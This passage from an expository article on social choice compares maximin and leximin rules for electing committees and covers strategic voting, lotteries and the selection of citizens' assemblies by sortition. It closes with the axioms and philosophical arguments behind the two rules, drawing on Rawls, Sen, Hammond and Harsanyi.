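| {a, b} | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| {a, c} | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
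| {b, c} | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

Leximin elects {a, b} on the honest ballots and {a, c} on the false ones. Under maximin, these two committees tie on the honest ballots, and {a, c} wins alone on the false ones. The free-rider gains a second approved member, and 98 voters lose one. The result would be the same if those 98 voters were 98 million, because a single outlying voter can outweigh any number of others under these rules. Under proportional approval voting, {a, b} wins by 149 points to 100.5 on the honest ballots and by 148 to 100 on the false ones.

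The proofs that free-riding cannot hurt the free-rider apply unchanged to a single committee, because they use only the scores. Dominik Peters proves in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (2021) that every rule for approval ballots that satisfies a minimal form of proportionality can be manipulated, even if voters can misreport only by dropping candidates they approve. Leximin satisfies justified representation, which is stronger than this minimal form, so the theorem applies to it.

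In *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Sinay and Gonen (2026) ask how many other ballots a voter must know before she can safely omit a candidate she approves of. Omitting the candidate is safe if it never leaves her worse off, whatever the unknown ballots contain, and sometimes leaves her better off. Under proportional approval voting with n voters and k seats, knowing n/k ballots, rounded up, can be enough, but knowing ⌊n/(k + 1)⌋ − 1 or fewer is never enough. With 1,000 voters and ten seats, 100 known ballots can be enough, but 89 or fewer never are.

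The upper figure also holds for leximin, which satisfies justified representation. If 100 other voters approve only c, then c is guaranteed a seat, so a voter who knows those ballots can leave c off their own without risking c's seat. Maximin gives no such guarantee because it fails justified representation.

Sinay and Gonen also propose a family of Thiele rules that resist free-riding better. A voter's j-th approved member is worth d/(j + d − 1) points, which gives proportional approval voting for d = 1 and approaches the utilitarian rule as d grows. With d = 2 in the same election, a voter who knows 152 or fewer ballots cannot safely drop any candidate, but the rule guarantees representation only to groups of 200 voters instead of 100. Leximin differs from proportional approval voting in the opposite direction, because its points fall much faster.

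### Padding a ballot

Minimax approval voting, which minimises the largest Hamming distance between the committee and any ballot, is open to a different kind of misreporting. LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta (2007), in *Some Results on Approximating the Minimax Solution in Approval Voting*, prove that voters can manipulate every algorithm that always finds an optimal committee. In their example, six voters fill two seats and approve {c, d}, {d, e}, {c, d, e}, {e}, {a, c, d, e} and {b, c, d, e}. The committees {d, e} and {c, e} tie, each with a largest distance of 2. If the first voter claims to approve a, b, c and d, both committees are at distance 4 from her ballot, and the rule elects {c, d}, the committee she wants.

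The voter gains by also approving two candidates who have no chance of winning. The same tactic cannot work under maximin or leximin with approval scores, because approving a losing candidate adds nothing to a voter's score for the winning committee. An added approval can change the result only if the added candidate wins a seat.

LeGrand and colleagues also describe a rule that nobody can manipulate. It picks one voter without looking at the ballots, then adds candidates to that voter's ballot or removes them until there are k. The committee's largest distance is at most three times the optimum, but the committee depends on only one voter's ballot. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) describes strategyproof rules with a better guarantee, 3 − 2/(k + 1) times the optimum. Byrka and Sornat (2014), in *PTAS for Minimax Approval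 Voting*, cite a proof that no strategyproof rule can guarantee less than 2 − 2/(k + 1) times the optimum. With four seats, the two factors are 2.6 and 1.6.

Barrot, Lang and Yokoo (2017), in *Manipulation of Hamming-based Approval Voting for Multiple Referenda and Committee Elections*, study rules that sort and weight the Hamming distances between the ballots and the outcome, with no fixed committee size. If the weights never increase from the largest distance to the smallest, voters can manipulate every such rule except the one that weights all distances equally, even when ties are broken at random. When every voter backs one side on each of a series of yes-or-no issues, a voter's satisfaction is the number of issues minus the Hamming distance, so the result covers maximin and leximin.

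They also simulated 10,000 elections from each of two models, with 25 voters and three to five candidates. The share of elections that some voter could manipulate rose almost steadily from the equal-weight rule towards minimax, and fell as the number of voters grew. But two rules at quite different distances from minimax were about equally open to manipulation.

### How far one ballot can move the result

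Under leximin, one changed ballot can replace the whole committee, even if the voter has no strategic motive. Suppose 96 voters approve a, c and d, and four others approve {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d} respectively. With two seats, leximin elects {c, d}, which gives the 96 voters two approved members each and the other four one each. If the voter who approves a and c drops c, {c, d} no longer contains anyone on her ballot. Only {a, b} gives every voter an approved member, so it wins, and the 96 voters go from two approved members each to one.

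Proportional approval voting can be just as unstable in close elections. *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat, 2025) cites a 2019 result by Gawron and Faliszewski that one extra approval can change the entire winning committee. But one ballot contributes at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k points to any committee, so it can overturn only a small lead, whereas under leximin it can overturn a lead of any size in total satisfaction.

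Kehne and colleagues use lotteries to limit such jumps, and measure how much one ballot can change a candidate's chance of election. They show that this change can be of order k/n for any rule that always satisfies justified representation. If n/k voters switch one by one to approving only a candidate who had little chance before, that candidate ends up with a guaranteed seat, so at least one switch must raise the chance by about k/n or more. Their own randomised rules limit the change to about k³/n, apart from logarithmic factors, so the protection is meaningful only when voters greatly outnumber seats.

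### Consequences for choosing a rule

Manipulability is a poor reason to choose between maximin and leximin, since voters can free-ride under both, and a successful free-ride does the voter little harm under either. The rules differ when a false ballot makes it impossible to give every voter an approved member. Suppose there are two seats, seven voters approve only a, two approve a and c, and one approves only d. Both rules elect {a, d}, which gives every voter one approved member.

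If one of the c supporters hides her approval of a, every committee leaves someone with a recorded score of 0. Leximin then elects {a, c}, which gives her a second approved member and leaves the only d supporter, who approves no one else, with none. Maximin ties all three committees, so a lottery might elect {c, d} and leave seven voters with no approved member. Leximin therefore covers as many voters as possible only according to the ballots cast, and a false ballot can leave uncovered the voter whom leximin is meant to protect.

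Free-riding is a stronger argument against both rules when voters can easily tell which candidates are safe, for example from polls or because they vote one after another. Lackner and colleagues note that members of a small group may notice free-riding and hold it against the free-rider, which would discourage it in a club or a faculty council. None of these studies measures how often real voters misreport, so they cannot show that the utilitarian rule would produce better committees in practice. Voters cannot gain by misreporting under that rule, but it can leave a large minority with no approved member.

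## Lotteries over committees

Elections usually use chance only to break ties between co-winners. A rule can instead choose a lottery over committees, such as the leximin lotteries that Hartman and colleagues' algorithm computes. Maximin and leximin then apply to the voters' expected scores rather than their actual ones.

Lotteries let a rule divide the chance of winning a seat between candidates, which can greatly change the result. Suppose there is one seat, 99 voters approve only a, and one voter approves only b. Without lotteries, leximin elects a. With a lottery that picks a with probability p, each of the 99 voters has an expected score of p and the other voter has 1 − p, so the lowest score is highest when p is 1/2. Maximin and leximin therefore both elect each candidate with probability 1/2.

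In the running election with four seats, the three parties' expected numbers of seats add up to 4, so both rules give each party 4/3. The expected total satisfaction is about 133, compared with 166 for the AABC committees that leximin elects without lotteries. One lottery that gives each party 4/3 seats in expectation picks AABC, ABBC or ABCC with equal probability. Another picks AAAA, BBBB or CCCC with equal probability, so one time in three it elects CCCC and leaves 99 of the 100 voters with nothing. The two lotteries are equally good under both rules, because only expected scores count.

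### Maximin lotteries still tie

Maximin can still produce ties when it chooses among lotteries over committees. Suppose there is one seat, voter 1 approves x, voter 2 approves y and z, and voter 3 approves x and z. Exactly one of voters 1 and 2 approves any given winner, so their expected scores add up to 1. The lowest expected score is therefore at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 exactly when x wins with probability 1/2, however the remaining probability is split between y and z.

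| Probabilities of x, y and z | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | wins | loses |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | wins | loses |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | wins | wins |

Under maximin, y and z can share the other half in any way, so there are infinitely many co-winners. Leximin gives the whole half to z, and the resulting lottery Pareto dominates all the other maximin co-winners.

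### Leximin lotteries agree on every voter's score

Each voter has the same expected score under every leximin-optimal lottery. Suppose instead that two optimal lotteries, X and Y, gave some voters different expected scores. Choosing between X and Y by a fair coin toss is itself a lottery, and it gives every voter the average of her two scores. This raises the lowest score among the voters whose scores differed and leaves the other voters' scores unchanged. The new lottery is therefore better under leximin, which contradicts the optimality of X and Y.

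Suppose lotteries X and Y tie under leximin but give some voters different scores. A combined lottery that uses X or Y with equal probability gives each voter the average of her two scores. Let m be the lowest score under either lottery among the voters whose scores differ, and suppose one of them has it under X. Each of these voters has two different scores, neither below m, so her average is above m. All other voters keep their scores. Compared with X, the combined lottery leaves the same number of voters at each score below m and fewer at m, so leximin ranks it above X. Since X and Y tie, leximin also ranks it above Y, so neither X nor Y was optimal.

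The proof does not work for single committees because two committees cannot be averaged into a third. Tied leximin committees can therefore favour different voters.

The same proof shows that the optimal scores do not depend on how many voters cast each ballot. If X were optimal for one copy of each ballot, Y were optimal for any other numbers of copies, and their scores differed, the combined lottery would beat X or Y. Leximin lotteries are therefore independent of cloning voters, which is why one supporter of b counts as much as 99 supporters of a. Leximin without lotteries lacks this property.

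### Selecting citizens' assemblies

These lotteries are mainly used to select citizens' assemblies, panels of residents who discuss a public issue and recommend policies. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) lists recent assemblies on food waste for the European Commission, climate policy in the Netherlands and drug use in Ireland.

Organisers typically invite thousands of people at random, but only about 2 to 5% agree to take part. Groups such as college graduates tend to be overrepresented in this pool of volunteers. Organisers therefore set quotas, for example that a panel of 40 must include 19 to 21 women, and then randomly choose a panel from the pool that meets them.

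*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) treats serving on the panel as a benefit to the volunteer. A volunteer scores 1 if selected and 0 otherwise, so her expected score is her chance of selection. Without a lottery, every panel of k people has k scores of 1 and the rest 0, so maximin, leximin and the utilitarian rule tie all valid panels. With a lottery, the volunteers' chances always add up to k, so the utilitarian rule still ties all lotteries. If there were no quotas, maximin and leximin would give each of n volunteers a chance of k/n.

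The worked example has five volunteers and three seats. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an old man and Ella is an old woman. The quotas require two young members and one old member, with at least one man and one woman. Five panels meet these quotas. The table compares three lotteries over these panels. One comes from LEGACY, which the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used before it adopted leximin.

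| Lottery | Alice | Bob | Ciara | Dan | Ella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | 7/12 | 2/3 | 7/12 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| A maximin lottery | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leximin | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The article gives Dan's chance under LEGACY as 1/2, but the probabilities of his four panels add up to 5/6. Bob and Ella compete for the one old seat, so no lottery can raise the lowest chance above 1/2. The maximin lottery in the table picks {Alice, Bob, Ciara} or {Alice, Dan, Ella} with equal probability, which guarantees Alice a seat. Leximin instead gives the three young volunteers an equal chance at the two young seats.

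### How the LEXIMIN algorithm works

LEGACY adds one member at a time. For each group with a quota, it divides the number of members still needed to reach the lower quota by the number of volunteers left in that group. It then draws the next member at random from the group with the highest ratio, and starts over if it cannot complete a valid panel. This usually finds a panel but does not control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

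Flanigan and colleagues give an example in which LEGACY leaves one person with almost no chance of selection. A panel of 200 needs at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives, and the pool has 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman. Drawing 100 women and 100 men at random would give everyone a 10% chance. LEGACY fills the first 198 seats by alternating between liberals and men, so the conservative woman's chance is at most 0.2%.

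Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, first computes an optimal lottery over panels and then draws a panel from it. There are usually too many valid panels to list, but a lottery over at most n + 1 of them is always enough to give the n volunteers their optimal chances. The algorithm finds suitable panels as follows:

1. Start with a few valid panels, and use a linear program to find the lottery over them with the highest lowest chance.
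2. The linear program also gives each volunteer a weight, which is positive only for volunteers whose chance is the lowest. Use an integer program to find the valid panel with the highest total weight. If its weight is higher than that of the panels in the lottery, add it and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, no lottery over valid panels has a higher lowest chance. Fix the chance of every volunteer with a positive weight, because these volunteers have the same chance in every optimal lottery.
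4. Repeat the procedure to raise the lowest chance among the remaining volunteers, until all chances are fixed.

At least one volunteer has a positive weight in every round, so the procedure always finishes. It resembles the method of raising everyone's score together, which can get stuck on single committees but not on lotteries. Even finding one valid panel is NP-hard, but integer programming software handles the quotas organisers use in practice.

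### Results against the earlier method

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY on ten real pools from six organisations. The table shows five of the pools. The LEGACY figures are 99% confidence upper bounds, estimated from 10,000 simulated panels per pool.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Equal chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN | LEXIMIN's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
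| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% | 67 minutes |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% | 7 minutes |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% | 1 minute |
| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% | 4.7% | 3 minutes |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% | 1 second |

In the median pool, 46% of the volunteers had a lower chance of selection under LEGACY than the worst-off volunteer had under LEXIMIN. LEXIMIN also reduced the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all chances are equal, by 5 to 16 percentage points in every pool except MASS LBP's, whose loose quotas left little to improve.

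The volunteers LEGACY rarely selected tended to have several features that were too common in the pool. They may volunteer more readily than others, but Flanigan and colleagues estimate that in a typical pool they would have to volunteer about 100 times as often as the average person to offset their low chances of selection. This is impossible when 2 to 5% of people volunteer.

### High chances and false answers

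Leximin raises the lowest chances even when this makes the highest chances very high. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) compares it with two other objectives. Minimax makes the highest chance as low as possible. Goldilocks minimises the sum of two ratios, the highest chance divided by k/n and k/n divided by the lowest chance, so it penalises both very high and very low chances.

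An example adapted from theirs shows the difference. A panel of 20 must have ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning members, and ten graduates and ten non-graduates. The pool contains 500 left-leaning graduates, 500 right-leaning non-graduates, 999 left-leaning non-graduates and one right-leaning graduate. To meet both quotas, any panel with a left-leaning non-graduate must also include the right-leaning graduate. The table assumes that volunteers with the same features have equal chances of selection.

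| Objective | Each left-leaning non-graduate | The right-leaning graduate | Everyone else | A left-leaning graduate who claims to lean right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 0.1% | 100% | 1.8% | 100% |
| Goldilocks | 0.03% | 32% | 1.9% | 22% |
| Minimax | 0.002% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Under leximin, a left-leaning graduate can raise her chance of selection from 1.8% to 100% by giving one false answer about her politics. Under minimax, the false answer gains her almost nothing, but the 999 left-leaning non-graduates have almost no chance of selection. Baharav and Flanigan report that the false answers organisers encounter usually come from individuals who claim to belong to marginalised groups, especially where the claim is hard to check.

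Larger pools do not necessarily solve the problem. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, show that volunteers can gain a lot by lying under leximin, and propose objectives under which the possible gain shrinks as the pool grows. Baharav and Flanigan prove that with c liars among n volunteers, the gain under leximin can be of order c/n, which does not shrink as the pool grows if a fixed share of volunteers lie. Under Goldilocks, the gain is at most of order √c/n. These rates hold if every combination of features has many volunteers, which is not the case in the example above.

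Baharav and Flanigan also tested the objectives on nine real pools of volunteers. Maximin and leximin make the lowest selection chance as high as possible by design, so the table shows their highest chance as a multiple of minimax's, which is the lowest possible. The table omits four pools in which the quotas force some volunteer's chance to 100% under any method.

| Pool | Highest chance, maximin | Highest chance, leximin | Highest chance, Goldilocks | Goldilocks's lowest chance, as a share of the best |
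|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 72% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 5 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 100% |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.38 | 70% |

Leximin's extra comparisons lowered the highest chance of selection in only one of the nine pools. Minimax gave at least one person no chance in eight of them. Leximin had a slightly lower Gini coefficient than Goldilocks. In one simulation, a volunteer claimed the most underrepresented answer to every question. She gained much less under Goldilocks than under maximin in two of the three pools shown. In the third, the quotas forced some chances to 100%, and duplicating the pool reduced her gain under Goldilocks but not under maximin.

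### Lotteries that the public can check

Volunteers cannot easily check a computer's random draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisation "of by for*" converted LEXIMIN's lottery into 1,000 equally likely panels, some of them identical, and numbered them from 000 to 999. Lottery machines then drew the three digits of the chosen panel's number at a live event. A volunteer on 47 of the panels could see that her chance of selection was 4.7%.

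Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, found in tests on real pools that this approach can be fair as well as transparent. Rounding to m panels can be done without changing anyone's chance of selection by more than the order of k/m, so organisers can reduce the error by adding a digit to m. Baharav and Flanigan found that 1,000 panels were enough to leave the highest and lowest chances under Goldilocks almost unchanged.

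### Same chances, different panels

Leximin determines each volunteer's chance of selection but not which volunteers serve together. In the five-volunteer example, LEXIMIN's lottery uses all five valid panels. Another lottery gives everyone the same chances without ever picking {Alice, Bob, Dan}. It picks {Alice, Bob, Ciara} and {Alice, Dan, Ella} with probability 1/3 each and the other two panels with probability 1/6 each.

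The choice of lottery matters because LEXIMIN uses few of the possible panels, so some pairs of volunteers may serve together almost always or never. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) studies two alternatives. MaxEntropy picks every valid panel with equal probability. FairMaxEntropy keeps each volunteer's chance of selection as computed by leximin or Goldilocks, but spreads the probability over panels as evenly as those chances allow.

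They collected 86 real pools, and compared the methods' chances on the 47 that all of them could handle:

| Method | Average lowest chance | Average highest chance | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 8.0% | 97.5% | 0.441 |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 95.8% | 0.443 |
| MaxEntropy | 3.4% | 90.9% | 0.478 |
| LEGACY | 2.1% | 87.6% | 0.505 |

Leximin and Goldilocks differ less here than in the nine earlier pools. The median highest chance was 100% under every method, so an objective that limits high chances would bring many organisers little benefit unless they also loosened their quotas.

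FairMaxEntropy's panels contained about 10% more distinct combinations of features than LEXIMIN's for the same target selection chances. De Azevedo and Gölz also removed one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and checked how often the panels still satisfied those quotas. In many cases, no panel in LEXIMIN's lottery satisfied them, while panels from the maximum-entropy methods did so more often.

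The new methods are slower and harder to turn into a public draw. Within its time limit, FairMaxEntropy could process leximin's selection probabilities for only 48 of the 86 pools. With 1,000 volunteers, drawing from a public list of 10,000 panels sampled from such a lottery may still change a volunteer's selection probability by up to 2.5 percentage points.

### Which objective organisers use

By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels, and organisations in the United States, Denmark, Germany and Belgium had also adopted it. Baharav and Flanigan still described leximin as the practical state of the art in 2024.

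De Azevedo and Gölz report that organisers widely use algorithms for maximin, leximin and Goldilocks, through the Sortition Foundation's open-source tool and the website panelot.org. The version of Goldilocks in use replaces the highest and lowest chances in the formula with smoother measures, so that the optimal chances are unique, as they already are under leximin. In April 2026, de Azevedo and Gölz were preparing to add MaxEntropy to panelot.org.

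## The fairness ideals behind each rule

The ethical case for both rules comes from philosophers' and economists' theories of justice for whole societies. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) argues for the difference principle, which holds that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Entrepreneurs may have better prospects than unskilled workers, for example, only if lowering the entrepreneurs' prospects would leave the workers worse off. Rawls asks which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or place in society. The conclusion of *Egalitarian Committee Scoring Rules* applies the same idea to elections. Voters who did not know how well the result would suit them would agree to protect whoever ends up worst off.

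The analogy between these rules and Rawls's difference principle is loose, because Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions. The difference principle compares social positions, each represented by a typical person, and measures their prospects by "primary goods" that people need for almost any kind of life, such as wealth, education and self-respect. Committee rules compare individual voters by how many committee members they approve. A lone voter with unusual tastes is not a social position, and her low score does not show that she is disadvantaged in any other way.

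### Why Rawls kept the simple form

Rawls's "lexical difference principle" is leximin applied to social positions, but he uses the simpler form of the principle, which corresponds to maximin, because he expects the two will hardly ever differ in practice.

That expectation rests on an assumption Rawls calls close-knitness: nobody's prospects can change without changing everyone else's, especially those of the least advantaged. On a graph of the worst-off group's prospects against those of the best-off, the curve may rise or fall but never runs flat. Rawls admits that flat stretches are conceivable, but he argues that when the better-off stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to help the less advantaged too. In an economy, a government could tax part of the gain and pass it on to them.

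Committee seats cannot be shared out like this. In the running election, with 66 A voters, 33 B voters and one C voter, suppose each party has one seat and a fourth seat goes to A. The A voters gain a second approved member, but none of that gain can be transferred to the C voter, whose score stays at 1. The lowest score cannot reach 2 until there are six seats. With four or five seats, it stays at 1 whichever parties get the extra seats, so maximin ranks those committees equally.

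Such ties seem to be common. For every kind of ballot that Böhm and colleagues tested, maximin had them in more than a third of the PrefLib elections. Lotteries make seats divisible, but they do not fully restore close-knitness either. In the earlier one-seat example with three voters, voter 3 could gain without affecting voters 1 and 2.

Rawls also argues that the difference principle is compatible with efficiency, because once it is satisfied, nobody can gain unless the least advantaged lose. This argument depends on close-knitness. Without it, maximin can elect a committee that another one Pareto dominates. Rawls introduces the lexical principle for cases where close-knitness fails, so his reasoning supports leximin over maximin for committees.

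### Arguments for maximin

Maximin is better defended as a guaranteed minimum that leaves everything above it open. Once every voter has an approved member, an organiser can fill the remaining seats in proportion to the number of voters, whereas leximin determines who gets them. One can reasonably believe that an organisation owes every member some representation without believing that the second-worst-off member should have priority next. This argument works only when there are enough seats to give everyone an approved member.

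*Egalitarian Committee Scoring Rules* gives a second argument, based on the diversity of opinions rather than of people. An advisory board needs to hear a concern that only one voter has thought of as much as one that half the voters share. Maximin fits this ideal as long as there are enough seats for every opinion, because adding copies of a ballot does not change which committees win.

### Arguments for leximin

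The economist Amartya Sen set out the lexicographic version of maximin in a 1970 book, which Rawls cites for the lexical principle. *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (Sen, 1976) adopts the name "leximin" and points out that maximin can violate even the Pareto principle. This is the simplest argument for leximin, because priority for the worst-off voter can justify taking something from others for her benefit, but not withholding something from them when she gains nothing from it.

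Another argument is that a voter who has the same utility under two committees should not affect the choice between them. Moulin calls this independence of unconcerned agents in *Cardinal Welfarism* and argues that without it, every small decision would first require a precise list of the people whose welfare counts. Leximin meets this condition but maximin does not, which is why a single blank ballot can make maximin tie all committees.

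When two committees have the same lowest score, leximin also ranks the one that leaves fewer voters with that score higher. One way to defend this is to treat each voter as having a claim that is stronger the lower her score would be. Equal claims on opposite sides cancel one for one, and a weaker claim never outweighs a stronger one. On this view, it matters whether one voter or five would be left with nothing.

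### One voter or five

Suppose that 94 voters approve only a, five approve only b, and one approves only c. There are two seats.

| Committee | Voters with no approved member | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 1 | ties for first | wins |
| {a, c} | 5 | ties for first | loses |
| {b, c} | 94 | ties for first | loses |

Under leximin, the c supporter's claim cancels one b supporter's claim. The other four b supporters' claims are unmatched, so b gets the seat.

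Some philosophers deny that helping more people is in itself a reason to choose an option. John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who can save either one stranger or five has no duty to save the five just because there are more of them, and that tossing a coin would give all six an equal chance. Maximin with a lottery among its co-winners comes close to this view. If each of the three committees has the same chance, every voter has a two-thirds chance of getting an approved member. But one time in three, the lottery leaves 94 of the 100 voters with no approved member, which is a serious drawback of giving everyone equal chances.

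Moulin gives an example in which the number of people and the strength of their preferences favour different outcomes. Five colleagues share an office and must choose one of six music programmes. The table shows the utility each person gets from a programme they like and from one they dislike.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the programme | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Dislikes the programme | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

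The groups who like the six programmes are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 5} and {3, 4, 5}. Persons 1 and 5 never like the same programme, so someone always has a utility of 0 and all six tie under maximin. The utilitarian rule chooses {1, 2} or {1, 3}, each with a total of 18. (Moulin's figure of 16 leaves out the people who dislike the programme.) Leximin chooses {2, 3, 5}, whose total is 16, because its sorted utilities are 0, 1, 3, 6, 6, compared with 0, 1, 1, 6, 10 for the utilitarian choices. This satisfies three people instead of two, without regard to how much person 1 loses.

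A third rule, the protective criterion, suits people who think that numbers should not count but want to avoid maximin's other faults. Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, characterise and compare all three rules. They study choices whose outcomes depend on an unknown state of the world, but the states can be read as voters. To compare two committees, the protective criterion leaves out every voter who has the same score under both, then compares the lowest remaining scores. Like leximin, it therefore ignores unaffected voters and never prefers a dominated committee, but like maximin, it also ignores how many voters share a ballot. In the example with one c supporter and five b supporters, it leaves out the 94 a supporters when comparing {a, b} with {a, c}. Each committee then has a lowest score of 0, so they tie.

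A drawback of the protective criterion is that its ties are not transitive, so it does not always produce a ranking. Suppose two voters have scores of 0 and 1 under committee X, 1 and 0 under Y, and 0 and 2 under Z. Z beats X, but Y ties with both. The rule can still elect every committee that no other committee beats. Congar and Maniquet show in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance* that only three criteria satisfy a list of conditions, including independence from unaffected states and from duplicated ones. These are the protective criterion, its optimistic mirror image, and a combination of the two. The advisory-board ideal of reflecting each opinion regardless of its support therefore fits the protective criterion better than it fits maximin.

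### The axioms that separate the two rules

Welfare economists have worked out which axioms lead to each rule. Their results concern rankings of lists that give each person a score, which can be any real number.

| Axiom | Requirement | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Two lists tie if they contain the same scores in a different order | yes | yes |
| Weak Pareto | A list is better if everyone's score is higher | yes | yes |
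| Strong Pareto | A list is better if nobody's score is lower and someone's is higher | no | yes |
| Hammond equity | A list is at least as good if the worse-off of two people gains, the other loses but stays ahead, and everyone else's score is unchanged | yes | yes |
| Weak Hammond equity | The same, but only for one worst-off person and an equally well-off group of all the others | yes | yes |
| Continuity | If lists that get closer and closer to a list L are all at least as good as M, so is L, and the same holds for "at most as good" | yes | no |
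| Separability | People with the same score under both lists do not affect the comparison | no | yes |

Hammond equity is named after the economist Peter Hammond, who proved in 1976 that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies it together with anonymity and strong Pareto. It applies whatever the size of the gain and loss, so the worse-off person may gain one point while the other loses 1,000. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) give a version for rules that turn people's utilities into a ranking of social outcomes. They require such a change to be a strict improvement, and add that the ranking of two outcomes may depend only on people's utilities under those two.

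Hammond equity gives priority to the worse-off rather than favouring equality. Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, compare the lists 11, 11, 1,000, 1,000 and 10, 100, 1,000, 1,000. Hammond equity favours the first, although common measures of inequality, including the Gini coefficient, rate it as more unequal. Their weak version avoids this because it applies only when one person is worse off than all the others, who are equally well off, so the change clearly reduces inequality. They prove that maximin is the only ranking that satisfies anonymity, weak Pareto, weak Hammond equity and continuity. Leximin satisfies all of these except continuity.

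The proof shows where the two rules part. Compare the lists 3, 3, 3 and 1, 100, 100, and introduce two more lists between them:

1. 1.5, 101, 101 is better than 1, 100, 100 by weak Pareto.
2. 2, 2.5, 2.5 is at least as good as 1.5, 101, 101 by weak Hammond equity.
3. 3, 3, 3 is better than 2, 2.5, 2.5 by weak Pareto.

So 3, 3, 3 is better than 1, 100, 100. The same steps work for any two lists with different minimums, so the list with the higher minimum is always better. Maximin and leximin agree in all these cases.

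Continuity and separability lead to different rankings of 3, 3, 3 and 3, 100, 100. Raising every score in the first list by a tiny amount makes it better than the second, and lowering every score by a tiny amount makes it worse. Continuity therefore requires the two lists to tie, as they do under maximin. Under separability, replacing the first person's score with 1,000 in both lists cannot change the comparison, because that person has the same score in each. The lowest scores are then 3 and 100, so the second list wins, as it does under leximin. Bosmans and Ooghe note that replacing continuity with separability in their theorem produces leximin. According to *Extreme Inequality Aversion Without Separability*, separability is part of what connects extreme inequality aversion with leximin in particular. Without it, extreme inequality aversion covers every rule that always gives priority to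 the worst-off.

No ranking can satisfy Hammond equity, continuity and strong Pareto together. With two people, Hammond equity ranks (1.1, 2) at least as high as (1, 100), and the same holds for (1.01, 2), (1.001, 2) and so on. By continuity, (1, 2) must then rank at least as high as (1, 100), but strong Pareto ranks (1, 100) strictly higher.

Continuity under small changes in scores is a weak reason to choose maximin. (Dong and Lederer use the same name for a different axiom, about copying an electorate, which both rules fail.) Suppose that one committee gives its worst-off voter 40 points and everyone else 90, while another gives its worst-off voter 40.001 and everyone else 41. Both rules choose the second committee. They differ only if the lowest scores are exactly equal, in which case leximin chooses the first committee and maximin treats the two as tied, even though everyone else scores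 49 points higher in the first. Continuity therefore does not prevent sudden changes in the winner. With approval scores it does not distinguish the rules, since whole numbers cannot get closer and closer without becoming equal.

Whole-number scores also weaken the case for leximin. Hammond equity compares four different scores, but with two seats a voter can only have a score of 0, 1 or 2, so the axiom never applies and the utilitarian rule satisfies every axiom in the table. The utilitarian rule first violates Hammond equity with four seats, when it ranks scores of 0 and 4 above 1 and 2. The theorems therefore show what each ideal involves but do not prove that a small committee election must use one of these two rules.

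Other researchers have derived the rules in related settings. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* characterises the lexicographic rule for choices under ignorance and links the result to social choice. *A characterization of the maximin rule in the context of voting* covers ranked ballots, where maximin orders the alternatives by their worst position on any ballot. The characterization uses five conditions, including one called Duplication.

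### Absolute priority

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, objects that the difference principle gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, however little she gains and however much others lose. In one example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months even if treated. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug. In another example, the principle requires society to pay for a very expensive treatment that slightly helps one severely disabled person, even if many others lose their chance of a higher education.

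Harsanyi mentions the lexical version of maximin in a footnote, but it does not avoid his objection, because it changes the result only when the worst-off person is indifferent. The objection applies equally to leximin committees, since every leximin winner is also a maximin winner. For committees, the objection is that a candidate c with only one supporter gets a seat however many voters approve both a and b.

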